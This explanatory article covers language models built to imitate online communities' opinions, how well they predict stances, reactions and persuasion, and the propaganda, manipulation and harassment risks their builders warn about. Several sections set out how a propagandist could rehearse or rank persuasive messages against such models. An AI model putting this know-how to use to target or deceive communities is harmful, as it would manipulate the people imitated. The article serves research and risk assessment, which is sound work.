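# Misuse of language models that reproduce community opinions: propaganda, manipulation, harassment and the proposed safeguards

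## How language models are made to reproduce a community's opinions

An opinion model is a language model trained or prompted to answer as members of a particular group would. Given the name of a politician or a rival group, it produces the kind of sentence that members of the imitated group tend to write. That group is often an online community, which researchers define by where users post, what they share or whom they repost. Social scientists build opinion models to study public opinion quickly and cheaply. Several of them have also warned that the same model could help a propagandist or the organiser of a harassment campaign target the community it imitates.

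A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picking one of the likelier ones, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the words already there. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that after "Can you come", a model gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, while after "Can you eat" the order reverses. Every opinion model relies on this dependence. Its builder can describe the group in the text that the model continues (prompting) or change the model itself by training it further on the group's own writing (fine-tuning).

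### Describing a person in the prompt

The prompting approach starts with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the 2022 preprint of *Out of One, Many*, Argyle's team of political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University argued that GPT-3 had learned many biases from many kinds of people, and that a suitable description in the prompt could make it reproduce one set of them at a time. Critics of such models had mostly treated their prejudices as a single fault that affected everything they wrote.

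Researchers had GPT-3 imitate people who had already answered real surveys. They used each respondent's survey record to write a short first-person self-description, then had GPT-3 continue it. In one study, the continuation was a list of four words describing Republicans or Democrats. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge a mix of lists written by humans and by GPT-3. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists.

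Argyle and colleagues called the procedure silicon sampling: asking a language model to answer a survey in the role of many described people. The "sampling" in the name refers to a correction. People who write on the internet are no fair cross-section of voters, so a model left to itself over-represents whoever writes most. Let V be an answer, say a vote, and B a personal background. The share of the population that gives answer V is then

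$$P(V) = \sum_{B} P(V \mid B)\, P(B)$$

The model supplies the first factor, how people of a given background answer. A nationally representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. In an invented example, the model answers yes for 80% of people with one background and 20% of people with another, and three quarters of online text comes from the first group. The uncorrected estimate of support is 65%. If the two backgrounds are equally common among voters, the corrected estimate is 50%. This correction assumes that the model's answers closely match those of the real group, a property Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, or fidelity for short. They claim fidelity for groups, but expressly not for any single person described to the model.

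Silicon sampling still works in much the same way. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, describe each respondent to the model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They read the probability of every answer option directly from the two open models they tested, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, but the closed GPT-6.1 Sol gives only its answer. Simulated respondents described only in this way follow the party line far more closely than real ones do. To correct this, they add traits to each description, drawn at random and kept fixed for that person: how closely the person follows politics, which values matter most to them, and on which issues they disagree with their party.

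A prompt can also name a community instead of a person. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tests models on 207 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, by having them write the comment that members of a given forum would post under a news article. One version of the prompt gives only the article, another adds the forum's name, and the fullest also includes the forum's description of itself and tells the model to reason about the community's values before writing. Developers can build an opinion model this way without collecting any posts, but they still need real comments to check it.

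Simulations have also grown larger. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, simulated ten million people reacting over eight rounds to news of an invented chemical attack on a subway. The team created the profiles by making slightly altered copies of those of about 90,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey. Asking the model about everyone in every round would have taken 80 million queries. Instead, the team asked about selected representatives, extended the answers to similar profiles, and spot-checked the result, which took about 210,000 queries and 27 hours. They state that this approximates the answers the model would have given if asked about everyone. However many people it includes, the simulation does not show whether the public would answer the same way.

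### Training on a community's own posts: CommunityLM

Prompting can draw only on what a model's training data already contained about a group. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, in this case the group's own writing. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), from MIT, applied fine-tuning to the tweets of Republicans and Democrats, and most later work on community models reuses part of its procedure.

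They selected 1,074,650 active users whose profiles placed them in the United States from a stream carrying a tenth of all tweets. They inferred each user's party from which politicians the user followed, out of a list of 457 Republicans and 473 Democrats. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democrats and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. The threshold was lower for Republicans because Twitter had fewer of them, and the team wanted the ratio between the two groups to roughly match surveys. This gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans. Fewer than a quarter of the users met either criterion, so the models represent committed partisans who post. The training data excludes users who followed politicians from both parties or hardly any politicians at all.

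They collected tweets that the partisans wrote between January 2019 and 10 April 2020, the day the survey they meant to predict began. After removing very short tweets, they had about 7.6 million Democratic and 4.76 million Republican tweets. They then randomly removed Democratic tweets until the two sets were the same size.

They then trained two copies of GPT-2, one on each set of tweets. GPT-2 is a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The version they used has 124 million parameters, about 1/1,400 as many as GPT-3, and they trained it on a gaming graphics card. Training the same network from scratch on the tweets alone gave worse results, probably because ordinary GPT-2 has already learned who the people in the questions are.

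The questions came from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey in which 3,080 adults rated 30 people and groups from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable) in April 2020. GPT-2 only continues text, so Jiang and colleagues turned each item into an unfinished phrase, either "X", "X is", "X is a" or "X is the", where X is the name. "X is the" worked best, while a bare name tends to produce fragments such as a row of question marks.

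One such phrase is "Dr. Fauci is a", about Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known doctor during the pandemic. The Democratic model's most likely next word is "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's three most likely are "liar" (3.0%), "joke" (2.7%) and "hero" (2.1%). A single answer from either model is therefore very weak evidence of the community's opinion. For each phrase, the team generated 1,000 answers and used an automatic classifier to mark each as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). They took the average as the community's stance, meaning how favourable it is towards the person or group. For instance, 500 negative, 300 neutral and 200 positive answers would give a stance of (200 − 500)/1,000 = −0.3.

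The average is an imperfect stand-in for opinion. An angry sentence defending a politician may well count against that politician, because the classifier scores the tone of the words. Many completions also repeat old text. Of the completions of "X is the", 65% from the Republican model and 70% from the Democratic one already appeared in the training tweets. To that extent, using the model amounts to looking up what partisans had written. With the best phrase, the method still identified which party liked a person or group better in 97% of cases.

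### Letting communities borrow from one another

Two political parties are a crude way to group people online. *Reading Between the Tweets* (He, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead identifies communities from what people shared, using a public collection of tweets about the 2020 US election. The researchers kept users who had more than 100 followers and had linked to at least one news article, which left 135,000 users and 41 million tweets. They then built a network connecting each user to the news outlets they had linked to, with more weight on connections that had more links. They used the Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method, to find groups of users and outlets with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. This produced 42 groups, and the researchers kept the 20 largest, whose members wrote more than 99% of the tweets.

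The largest community has 38,900 users, who mostly share Fox News, Breitbart and the New York Post. An automatic classifier labels only 5% of its tweets as liberal. The second largest shares the New York Times and the Washington Post, and the classifier labels 90% of its tweets as liberal. Several smaller communities are close to evenly split. One of them, with 1,200 users who favour Axios but also link to the right-wing site warroom.org, is 49% liberal and does not fit a two-party scheme.

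CommunityLM trains a separate GPT-2 on each community's tweets. He and colleagues do this for twenty communities and add a rule for sharing training text between them. They reason that a repost usually signals agreement, so a community probably has a good deal in common with the communities it reposts. For each community, they count how often its members repost tweets from each of the twenty, including their own, and turn the counts into weights that add up to one. At intervals during training, they rebuild the community's training set from these weighted sources, a step they call message passing.

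Write $D_i$ for the tweets of community $i$ and $|D_i|$ for their number. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of its reposts that come from community $j$, and let $r_i^{lib}$ and $r_i^{con}$ be the liberal and conservative fractions of community $i$'s own tweets. The new training set is

$$D_i' = \sum_{j} \Big[\, \mathrm{sample}\big(D_j^{lib},\; w_{ij}\, r_i^{lib}\, |D_i|\big) + \mathrm{sample}\big(D_j^{con},\; w_{ij}\, r_i^{con}\, |D_i|\big) \Big]$$

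where the sum runs over every community that $i$ reposts, and $\mathrm{sample}(D, k)$ means $k$ tweets picked at random from $D$.

He and colleagues illustrate the rule with a community of 100 tweets, 70 liberal and 30 conservative. Of its reposts, 50% come from its own members, 40% from a second community and 10% from a third. The second community therefore contributes 40 tweets (0.4 × 100), of which 28 are liberal (0.7 × 40) and 12 are conservative (0.3 × 40).

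| Source of the tweets | Repost weight | Liberal | Conservative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community itself | 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Second community | 0.4 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Third community | 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| New training set | 1.0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

He and colleagues deliberately give the new set the same size and 70:30 split of liberal to conservative tweets as the old one. The second community would therefore contribute 28 liberal tweets and 12 conservative ones even if it were overwhelmingly conservative. Borrowing can change the topics and tone of the training text, but not that split. It helps where a community hardly mentions a person whom its neighbours discuss at length.

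The contribution of the repost network itself is less certain. The team repeated the training with random weights in place of the real ones. Training with the real weights worked better for three of the four unfinished phrases, but slightly worse for "X is the", the best phrase for comparing communities.

He and colleagues followed CommunityLM's questioning method, but kept only the longest 850 of every 1,000 answers to remove those that broke off at once. The resulting ranking of the 20 communities, from most to least favourable, correlated at about 0.5 with a ranking derived from the survey. The team still used GPT-2 in 2024 because larger open models had been trained on text from after the survey, which would have spoiled the test, and because GPT-4 refused to voice personal opinions. Such refusals come from alignment, the extra training by which developers shape a model's behaviour. Lyman,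 Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, have since compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models to find out how alignment affects silicon sampling.

### A community model from a ready-made pipeline

In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) published code that turns a list of subreddits into a trained and tested opinion model, so building one no longer requires a custom pipeline. Their trial run covers 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities, with 16 million comments from January 2022 to April 2026. The program profiled all 301,429 users who had made at least ten comments across two or more of these subreddits. An optional step disguises their names.

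The study mainly compares five ways to define a community: the subreddit itself, users who frequent the same forums, users who write about similar things, a blend of those last two, and users who reply to one another. For each definition, the researchers trained a version of Granite 4.1-3B, an IBM model with about three billion parameters, on the ten largest resulting communities. Each training example begins with an instruction that names the community, followed by a post, some of the comments beneath it and a member's actual reply. After training, a user can switch communities by changing the name in the instruction.

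Ghaffari and colleagues freeze the model's three billion parameters in compressed form and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter (the technique is known as QLoRA). Where the original network multiplies by a large table of numbers $W$, the adapted one multiplies by $W + BA$, up to a scaling factor on $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the width they chose, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of four million. The adapter is saved as a small file that its owner can store and share separately from the base model.

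All five adapters predicted real replies better than plain Granite did. Perplexity, the usual measure, falls as a model gives more probability to the words people wrote. It dropped from 58.0 with plain Granite to between 38.3 and 49.0 with the adapters. A good part of that gain is not specific to any community, because an adapter trained on all the comments together, with no community named, reached 45.1, which is better than one of the five.

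The team also tested whether the communities stayed distinct by having a classifier guess which of the ten communities each generated comment imitated. When each subreddit was its own community, the classifier scored 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.10 for blind guessing. When the communities were groups of users who write about similar things, it scored 0.13. Yet the subreddit adapter's more recognisable comments, taken together, resembled real ones least of the five, while the similar-topics adapter's resembled them most. A small model trained with little compute thus readily learns how people talk on Reddit but learns little about how forums differ. Forums about city life may be a hard case, and the differences could well be easier to learn between communities that quarrel over politics. Ghaffari and colleagues list polarisation among the settings they would like to see studied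 next.

### What the models are for, and what their makers fear

With CommunityLM, Jiang and colleagues wanted to give people an easy way to see the other party's view of the world and so get out of their echo chambers, while He and colleagues hope to better understand polarisation and misinformation. Argyle and colleagues point out that researchers can test question wordings, or find out which variables matter, before paying human respondents. Their entire four-word study cost 29 dollars on GPT-3. Later papers add other uses, including mock focus groups and more representative chatbots in *More Is Not More* (2026), and trial runs of public policies in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026).

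Many of these uses involve predicting how a group would react to something before the group sees it. A propagandist could test a draft rumour on the model in the same way that a health office could test a draft leaflet, so it is unsurprising that warnings appeared along with the method.

Argyle and colleagues wrote in their first paper that models of such fidelity, combined with other advances, could serve to target human groups for misinformation, manipulation and fraud. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-3 simulates human subpopulations for social research*, a news report on the study, rendered this as a fear that someone could test groups for their susceptibility to deception, which goes further than the paper does. The report also quoted Jack Clark, editor of the newsletter Import AI, who could imagine people simulating influence operations before carrying them out on the internet. (An influence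 operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it.)

Jiang and colleagues worry instead that using a model to predict a community's opinions, without asking its members any more, could erase individual voices. They answer that their model is a starting point and no substitute for engaging with the community itself, and that simpler automatic methods make more mistakes and are therefore more unfair. The second point only compares automatic methods with each other, so it does not address the concern about replacing people. They respond to that concern only by advising readers to talk to the community as well. Their ethics section does not discuss manipulation.

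Two years later, He and colleagues did acknowledge that their methods could help someone manipulate public opinion or target particular communities with propaganda or harassment. They condemn such use and believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, but they estimate neither. Their code and data are public, and people who download them are not bound by the condemnation.

In 2026 the warnings became more frequent and much more specific. *VASTU* (2026), a study of whether language models recognise community values, warns that someone could work out what a community rewards and use that to push content up its rankings. The ethics section of *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) discusses the imitation of individual users, for which five to ten of a person's posts were enough to get strong results, and disinformation tailored to an audience's profile. *We Need Strong Preconditions*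 warns of social control as well as manipulation.

Clark's idea of a rehearsal now appears in research papers. Bang and colleagues list "pre-testing manipulative messaging at scale" among the risks of simulated publics. Zheng and colleagues mention propaganda optimisation, and refuse to endorse using their ten-million-person simulation for political persuasion or voter targeting without independent review and checks against real data.

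In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what a rehearsal would look like, although they ran their experiment to audit the simulator. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama and had a language model estimate one participant's stance in each. A model then rewrote the message that participant was about to reply to, and the simulator estimated the stance again. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, and stance running from −1 to 1, rewording alone barely changed the average (−0.007), while extra arguments raised it by 0.080 and a meme by 0.088. Zhang and colleagues report these as gains of 45% and 49%, but the percentages are large because the starting average was only 0.179. They do not suggest that any real participant would have changed their stance. They acknowledge that the procedure could be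 used to craft persuasive messages, and for that reason they released nothing built for persuasion beyond the audit itself.

Both Zhang's and Bang's teams also mention the danger that someone could pass off simulated answers as genuine public opinion. Unlike a rehearsal, which is useful only if the model is right about the community, a forged poll only has to look plausible.

All these warnings are inferences from what the models can do. None reports a case of misuse or tries to measure the harm, and some builders give no warning. Ghaffari and colleagues, for example, released a complete pipeline without discussing misuse. *More Is Not More* states that misuse was feasible before the paper appeared, and that several methods now in use, such as adding randomness or a bare demographic label, add almost nothing to the range of opinions a model produces. These two points have opposite implications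 for marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people can already do without it. If misuse was already feasible, one more paper adds little risk, but if the common methods fail, a paper that shows which ones work could be a real help to someone planning misuse.

The ethics section of *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the risk of political microtargeting as greatest when the builder of the simulation has little data on the group, because the simulated opinions can then seem plausible but differ greatly from the group's real ones. Anyone who acted on them, with good intentions or bad, would be addressing views the group does not hold.

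## Testing what the model can predict about a community

An opinion model helps a propagandist only where its answers are right, so anyone who builds or reviews one needs to measure its accuracy. A propagandist might want to predict a community's general stance towards a politician or group, its likely reaction to a piece of news, or which of several messages would do most to change what its members think or do. These abilities need separate tests, because a model can have one without the others. Most of the high scores in the literature are for predicting general stance, which helps an attacker least because the community's own posts already show whom its members like.

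A score also means little without a comparison. If a plain search of the posts does nearly as well as the model, or the same model does nearly as well when its prompt leaves out the community, then the imitation adds little risk, even if its score is high.

### General stance

In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues used two models, one for each party, to predict which party was friendlier to each of the 30 people and groups in a survey. With the best unfinished phrase as the prompt, the models were correct for an average of 97.3% of them, or about 29 of 30, over five runs.

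The same team tried a method that takes much less computation because it generates no text. They searched each party's tweets for the target's surname (or the name of the group), ran the tone classifier on the tweets they found, and averaged the results. This got 28 of the 30 right, or 93.3%. GPT-3 Curie, a version of GPT-3 with no extra training, also got 28 right when the prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", but only 25 with each of the other three phrases. The search was sensitive to wording too, and got 26 right when it looked for full names.

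Models trained on the community's posts therefore got about one more target in thirty right than a search of the same posts. Many of the questions were also easy. Fourteen of the targets are politicians who have run or served as Democrats or Republicans, and two more are the parties themselves. Answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70%. The trained models missed only "White people", whom the two parties rated just 5.9 points apart on the 100-point scale. The search failed on illegal immigrants and big business, where the parties differ more, so the trained models had a real advantage on those two.

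A national survey may also be the wrong benchmark, because the model is supposed to imitate particular Twitter users and not party supporters in general. Both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, very highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter. The search of real tweets ranked Yang first of 16 public figures among Democrats and third among Republicans. A pollster would count such high ratings as an error, but someone who wanted to reach those Twitter users would not.

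He and colleagues set their models a harder task, with 20 communities instead of two parties. For each target, they ranked the communities from most to least favourable, and for each community, they ranked the 30 targets. They compared both rankings with the survey using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was about 0.50 for ranking communities and 0.16 for ranking targets within a community, though the 0.16 covers only the ten largest communities. Every model the team tried gave negative correlations for the other ten, which had fewer than half a million tweets each. The models got the ranking within a community mostly wrong, and an attacker who has already chosen a community would want that ranking to see whom its members admire or resent most.

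The 0.50 needs a closer look, because nobody had surveyed the 20 communities. He and colleagues built their benchmark from the average ratings that liberals and conservatives gave in the national survey, weighted by the make-up of each community. Let $s_j^{lib}$ and $s_j^{con}$ be those two ratings for target $j$, and let $r_i^{lib}$ and $r_i^{con}$ again be the liberal and conservative fractions of community $i$'s tweets. The benchmark score is

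$$s_{ij} = r_i^{lib}\, s_j^{lib} + r_i^{con}\, s_j^{con} = s_j^{con} + r_i^{lib}\,\big(s_j^{lib} - s_j^{con}\big)$$

The second form follows because the two fractions add up to one. For a given target, the liberal share is the only quantity in this form that differs between communities.

Suppose liberals give a politician 80 points and conservatives give 20. A community whose tweets are 90% liberal then scores 74, one at 49% scores 49.4, and one at 5% scores 23. For every target, the benchmark ranks the communities by their liberal share, or in reverse order if conservatives like the target better. A libertarian forum and a centrist one with the same liberal share would get the same score on every target. The correlation of 0.50 therefore measures how well the models recover each community's position between left and right. Anything a model had learned about a community's more unusual opinions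 would have lowered the model's score.

This also makes it hard to interpret the test that replaced the real repost weights with random ones. For the best phrase, "X is the", the random weights scored 0.512 and the real ones 0.498, while training with no borrowing scored 0.453. For the other three phrases, the real weights scored higher than the random ones by between 0.016 and 0.047. Both sets of weights preserve each community's split of liberal and conservative tweets, and the benchmark contains nothing else about the community, so it cannot show whether the repost network teaches a model what a community's members think. Testing that requires new evidence from the community, such as a poll of its members or comments they wrote after the training data ends.

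### Reactions to a particular event

*Handle with CARE* uses real comments of this kind. Its test set contains 2,194 posts from 2020 that link to news articles about the coronavirus, spread over 207 subreddits, with up to five of the most upvoted replies to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each wrote one comment per post with each of three prompts. The simplest prompt gave only the article, and the fullest added the subreddit's description and reasoning. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment. The study groups the 362 tones into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes. Human checkers accepted 96.6% of GPT-5's labels in a validation sample.

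The study first averages each forum's comments into a profile of how positive the community is, how much its attitude varies and how many tones it uses. On this test alone, the method appears to work, because adding the forum's name brought the simulated profiles much closer to the real ones, especially with the newer model.

The match with the reactions to individual news items was much less impressive:

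| Who wrote the comment | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Share of sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 0.63 | 0.36 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, forum named | 0.62 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, description and reasoning | 0.60 | 0.31 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 0.59 | 0.31 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, forum named | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, description and reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 23% |
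| Tone picked at random | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 1.00 | 24% |

A model can reproduce a community's overall profile well and still predict its reactions poorly. If a forum welcomes one article and attacks the next, and a model predicts the reverse, the average attitude is exactly right but both predictions are wrong. Something similar happened with sarcasm. With the fullest prompt, both models came within a percentage point of the real share of sarcastic comments, which was 22%, but the tone of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments matched the real ones less often than before. The prompt had corrected the amount of sarcasm but not which articles received it.

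The attitude scores are well above chance and not far below that of the most upvoted real comment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the article, did as well as any other combination of model and input. It was predicting how people on Reddit tend to react to a given kind of news, which requires no model of the community. Naming the forum most clearly improved the rank correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts, which rose from 0.13 to 0.34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.27 without the name, and the most upvoted real comment reached 0.57.

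The gains were also uneven. With the newer model, the fullest prompt matched the forum's tone better than the article alone did for 88 forums and worse for another 88. With the older model, it did better for 71 and worse for 103. *Handle with CARE* does not explain which communities got worse results, and an average over all of them would hide these losses. Both models also tended to write negative comments where the real reaction was neutral or positive. Since the articles date from 2020, the models' training data may well have included the news, and possibly some of the Reddit threads. Their accuracy could be lower on an event that nobody has written about yet.

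An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, asked whether a model that imitates a community can respond as its members would to an event the model does not know about. They used Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers, and tweets by American liberals and conservatives from the 2024 election. Some models were only told to play a Russian or Ukrainian blogger, while others were trained further on posts from before the event. To simulate not knowing about the event, the researchers found the parts of the network most closely tied to it and reduced their influence. They also disguised the questions, for example by describing the massacre of civilians in Bucha as alleged crimes in "a Ukrainian town".

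For each event, experts had sorted the bloggers' real posts by how they dealt with the evidence. Russian bloggers tended to call the Bucha killings staged, or to cite official denials and the lack of formal proof. Ukrainian bloggers described the bodies and the wrecked houses, or condemned the killers outright. The models that imitated a community produced much the same mix of responses as its members, even when their knowledge of the event was suppressed. A plain instruction was enough to make a model do this. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two mixes, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Models that imitated the opposing community, or none, had average divergences of 0.300 to 0.435, clearly higher than those of the matching models.

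These findings are compatible with those of *Handle with CARE*, because Gerard and colleagues compared profiles, meaning the mix of responses over many posts about one event. They used only three categories for the Russian reaction to Bucha (one of them "none of these") and did not check whether each response matched the one that members gave to the same prompt. They asked every question five times and found that the matching models were consistent, with an average entropy below 0.7 bits (four answers of one type and one of another would give 0.72). A crude stereotype would be just as consistent, so consistency does not add to the evidence of accuracy.

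The two studies suggest that a model can apply a community's usual way of responding to a new event, and that this works best for communities as sharply opposed as the two sides in a war. A propagandist could use such a model to predict that pro-Russian bloggers will call a report staged, but anyone who has read those bloggers for a week could predict the same thing. Finding a story that would provoke an unusual reaction is harder, and so far the models are poor at it.

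### What a community rewards

Votes are another way to test a model, because they show which comments a community approved of. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. In the most direct task, a model reads a profile of the community, a post and about four real replies, and picks the reply that members voted for most. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 39%. When the models ranked all the replies, the best rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which also runs from −1 to 1) was 0.17.

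The same models were far better at recognising a community. Given a post, the replies and the votes on each, GPT-4o picked the right forum from a list 84% of the time. When Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of that accuracy, so it had mostly identified the forums from their topics and vocabulary. Testing an opinion model by whether its output sounds like the right community is likely to confuse vocabulary with preferences in the same way, since a model can reproduce a community's vocabulary without reproducing its preferences.

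*CommunityBench* also reports that models were markedly less accurate for forums with few subscribers. Accuracy rose with the amount of detail in the prompt. Raw conversations worked better than a written summary, which worked better than the forum's basic description. Small communities therefore have some protection from misuse as long as their conversations are hard to collect.

*VASTU* sets a simpler task, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, and allows models to be trained for it. The model must tell comments in the top 5% of a forum's votes from those in the bottom 70%. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when given the forum's name and description and the comment being answered. Two models with only four billion parameters reached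 0.70 and 0.71 with the same information after fine-tuning on comments from these forums. ModernBERT, a text classifier that cannot generate text, reached 0.74 when trained separately for each forum.

Without special instructions, the prompted models overlooked more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. They favoured long, polite, earnest comments and marked down swearing, short jokes and references that only members would understand. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, did no better than the others. A propagandist would therefore gain more from a small model and a large collection of the community's posts than from a large commercial model with a clever prompt.

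Most of that gain, however, came from learning what Reddit users in general vote for, rather than what one community prefers. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, only 0.01 below the average of the models trained on separate forums. The score probably also overstates the classifiers' ability, because the test leaves out every comment between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where the decision is hardest. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and a forum's preferences may have changed a good deal since.

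Predicting how individuals will react is harder still. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, models given only a description of each Serbian participant predicted their reactions to posts with a score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study calls this weak, but argues that someone who runs thousands of such agents could still gain a useful capability. That depends on how far the agents share the same errors, because averaging their predictions removes only independent errors. The study found a general bias towards positive reactions, which averaging would not remove.

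Giving models more detail about each person has not solved the problem so far. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a Science News article, describes a study of digital twins, models set up to answer as particular real people. The study found that digital twins do not yet reproduce those people's views.

### Which message will work

A community's likes and dislikes only roughly indicate what would change its members' minds. Researchers usually measure persuasion by the treatment effect, which is the average change in an answer or behaviour that a message causes, relative to a comparison group. To predict this effect, they use silicon sampling and show the message to only some of the simulated respondents. The predicted effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

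The largest test of this idea began as a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85 in the preprint) and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just recalling results it had read in training. It also stayed high for well-known open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's supervision.

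The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the *Nature* paper, puts them at around twice the real ones. The preprint corrects for this by multiplying every prediction by 0.56. If the model predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 10 percentage points, the corrected forecast is 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 points. A rival message with a predicted effect of 6 points comes down to about 3.4, so the order stays the same and someone choosing between drafts doesn't need the correction. It matters more to a person deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, or to a reviewer estimating harm, who would otherwise overstate it by nearly half its predicted size.

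The model may rank drafts on one subject less accurately than its correlation of 0.85 across many experiments suggests. Some topics move people far more than others, and a model can achieve much of that correlation by predicting which topics those are. The paper's second archive is a closer test of whether a model could help a propagandist choose between drafts. It contains 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions side by side, with 606 effects in total. Correlations there were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

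Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that the model was much worse at predicting how an effect differs between groups. Suppose a message moves Republicans by 4 points and Democrats by 1. The average effect may be easy to predict, but choosing the message specifically for Republicans depends on predicting the 3-point difference. Such differences are usually small, and experiments measure them less precisely than averages, so even a perfect forecaster would score lower on them. *The AI interviewer* cites a similar pattern from 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

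The most important limit on the misuse of community models to target messages is that the evidence for predicting persuasion is strongest for Americans as a whole and weakest for the differences between communities that would justify building a separate model of each. None of these experiments used a model trained on one online community's posts. Such a model might do better, but its builder would have to show this with real experiments on the community's members.

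Models predict behaviour outside surveys less consistently. *The AI interviewer* mentions an accuracy of about 78% across 276 field experiments in economics. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that, in the same line of research, models did worse in studies of gender and in non-Western countries.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its results are a poor guide to the limits of current models. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and 119 human experts forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecasts and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. A single experiment is weak evidence, but the improvement from one generation of models to the next is very large.

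Fine-tuning on the right data also improves predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 past experiments and fine-tuned models on them. The simulations became more accurate even for studies the models had never seen. Their strongest model has 14 billion parameters and builds on Qwen, an open-weight family. A reviewer should therefore rerun any such test on a current model, ideally after fine-tuning, before treating a low score as a sign of safety.

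### Picking out the most harmful content

To test one kind of misuse directly, Ashokkumar and colleagues examined whether GPT-4 could tell which social media posts were likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley summarizes the concern: the model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but could still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. Ranking posts resembles the ordinary work of a moderator or public health researcher, so a rule against writing harmful text does not cover it. The paper's proposed guardrails respond to this gap.

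How much a propagandist would gain depends on the accuracy of the ranking, the number of drafts and how much they differ. If predicted and real effects follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, choosing the draft with the highest prediction out of $n$ beats choosing at random by

$$\text{expected gain} = r\,\sigma\,e_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects and $e_n$ is how far the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For ten drafts, $e_n$ is about 1.54.

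In an invented case, the real effects of ten misleading posts have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Choosing the post with a perfect forecast would gain about 1.5 points over choosing at random. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects would gain 1.3 points, and those with a correlation of 0.3 about half a point. Even a mediocre ranking helps someone who can reach millions of people at no extra cost. But if all ten posts are about equally persuasive, the standard deviation is close to zero and even a perfect ranking gains almost nothing.

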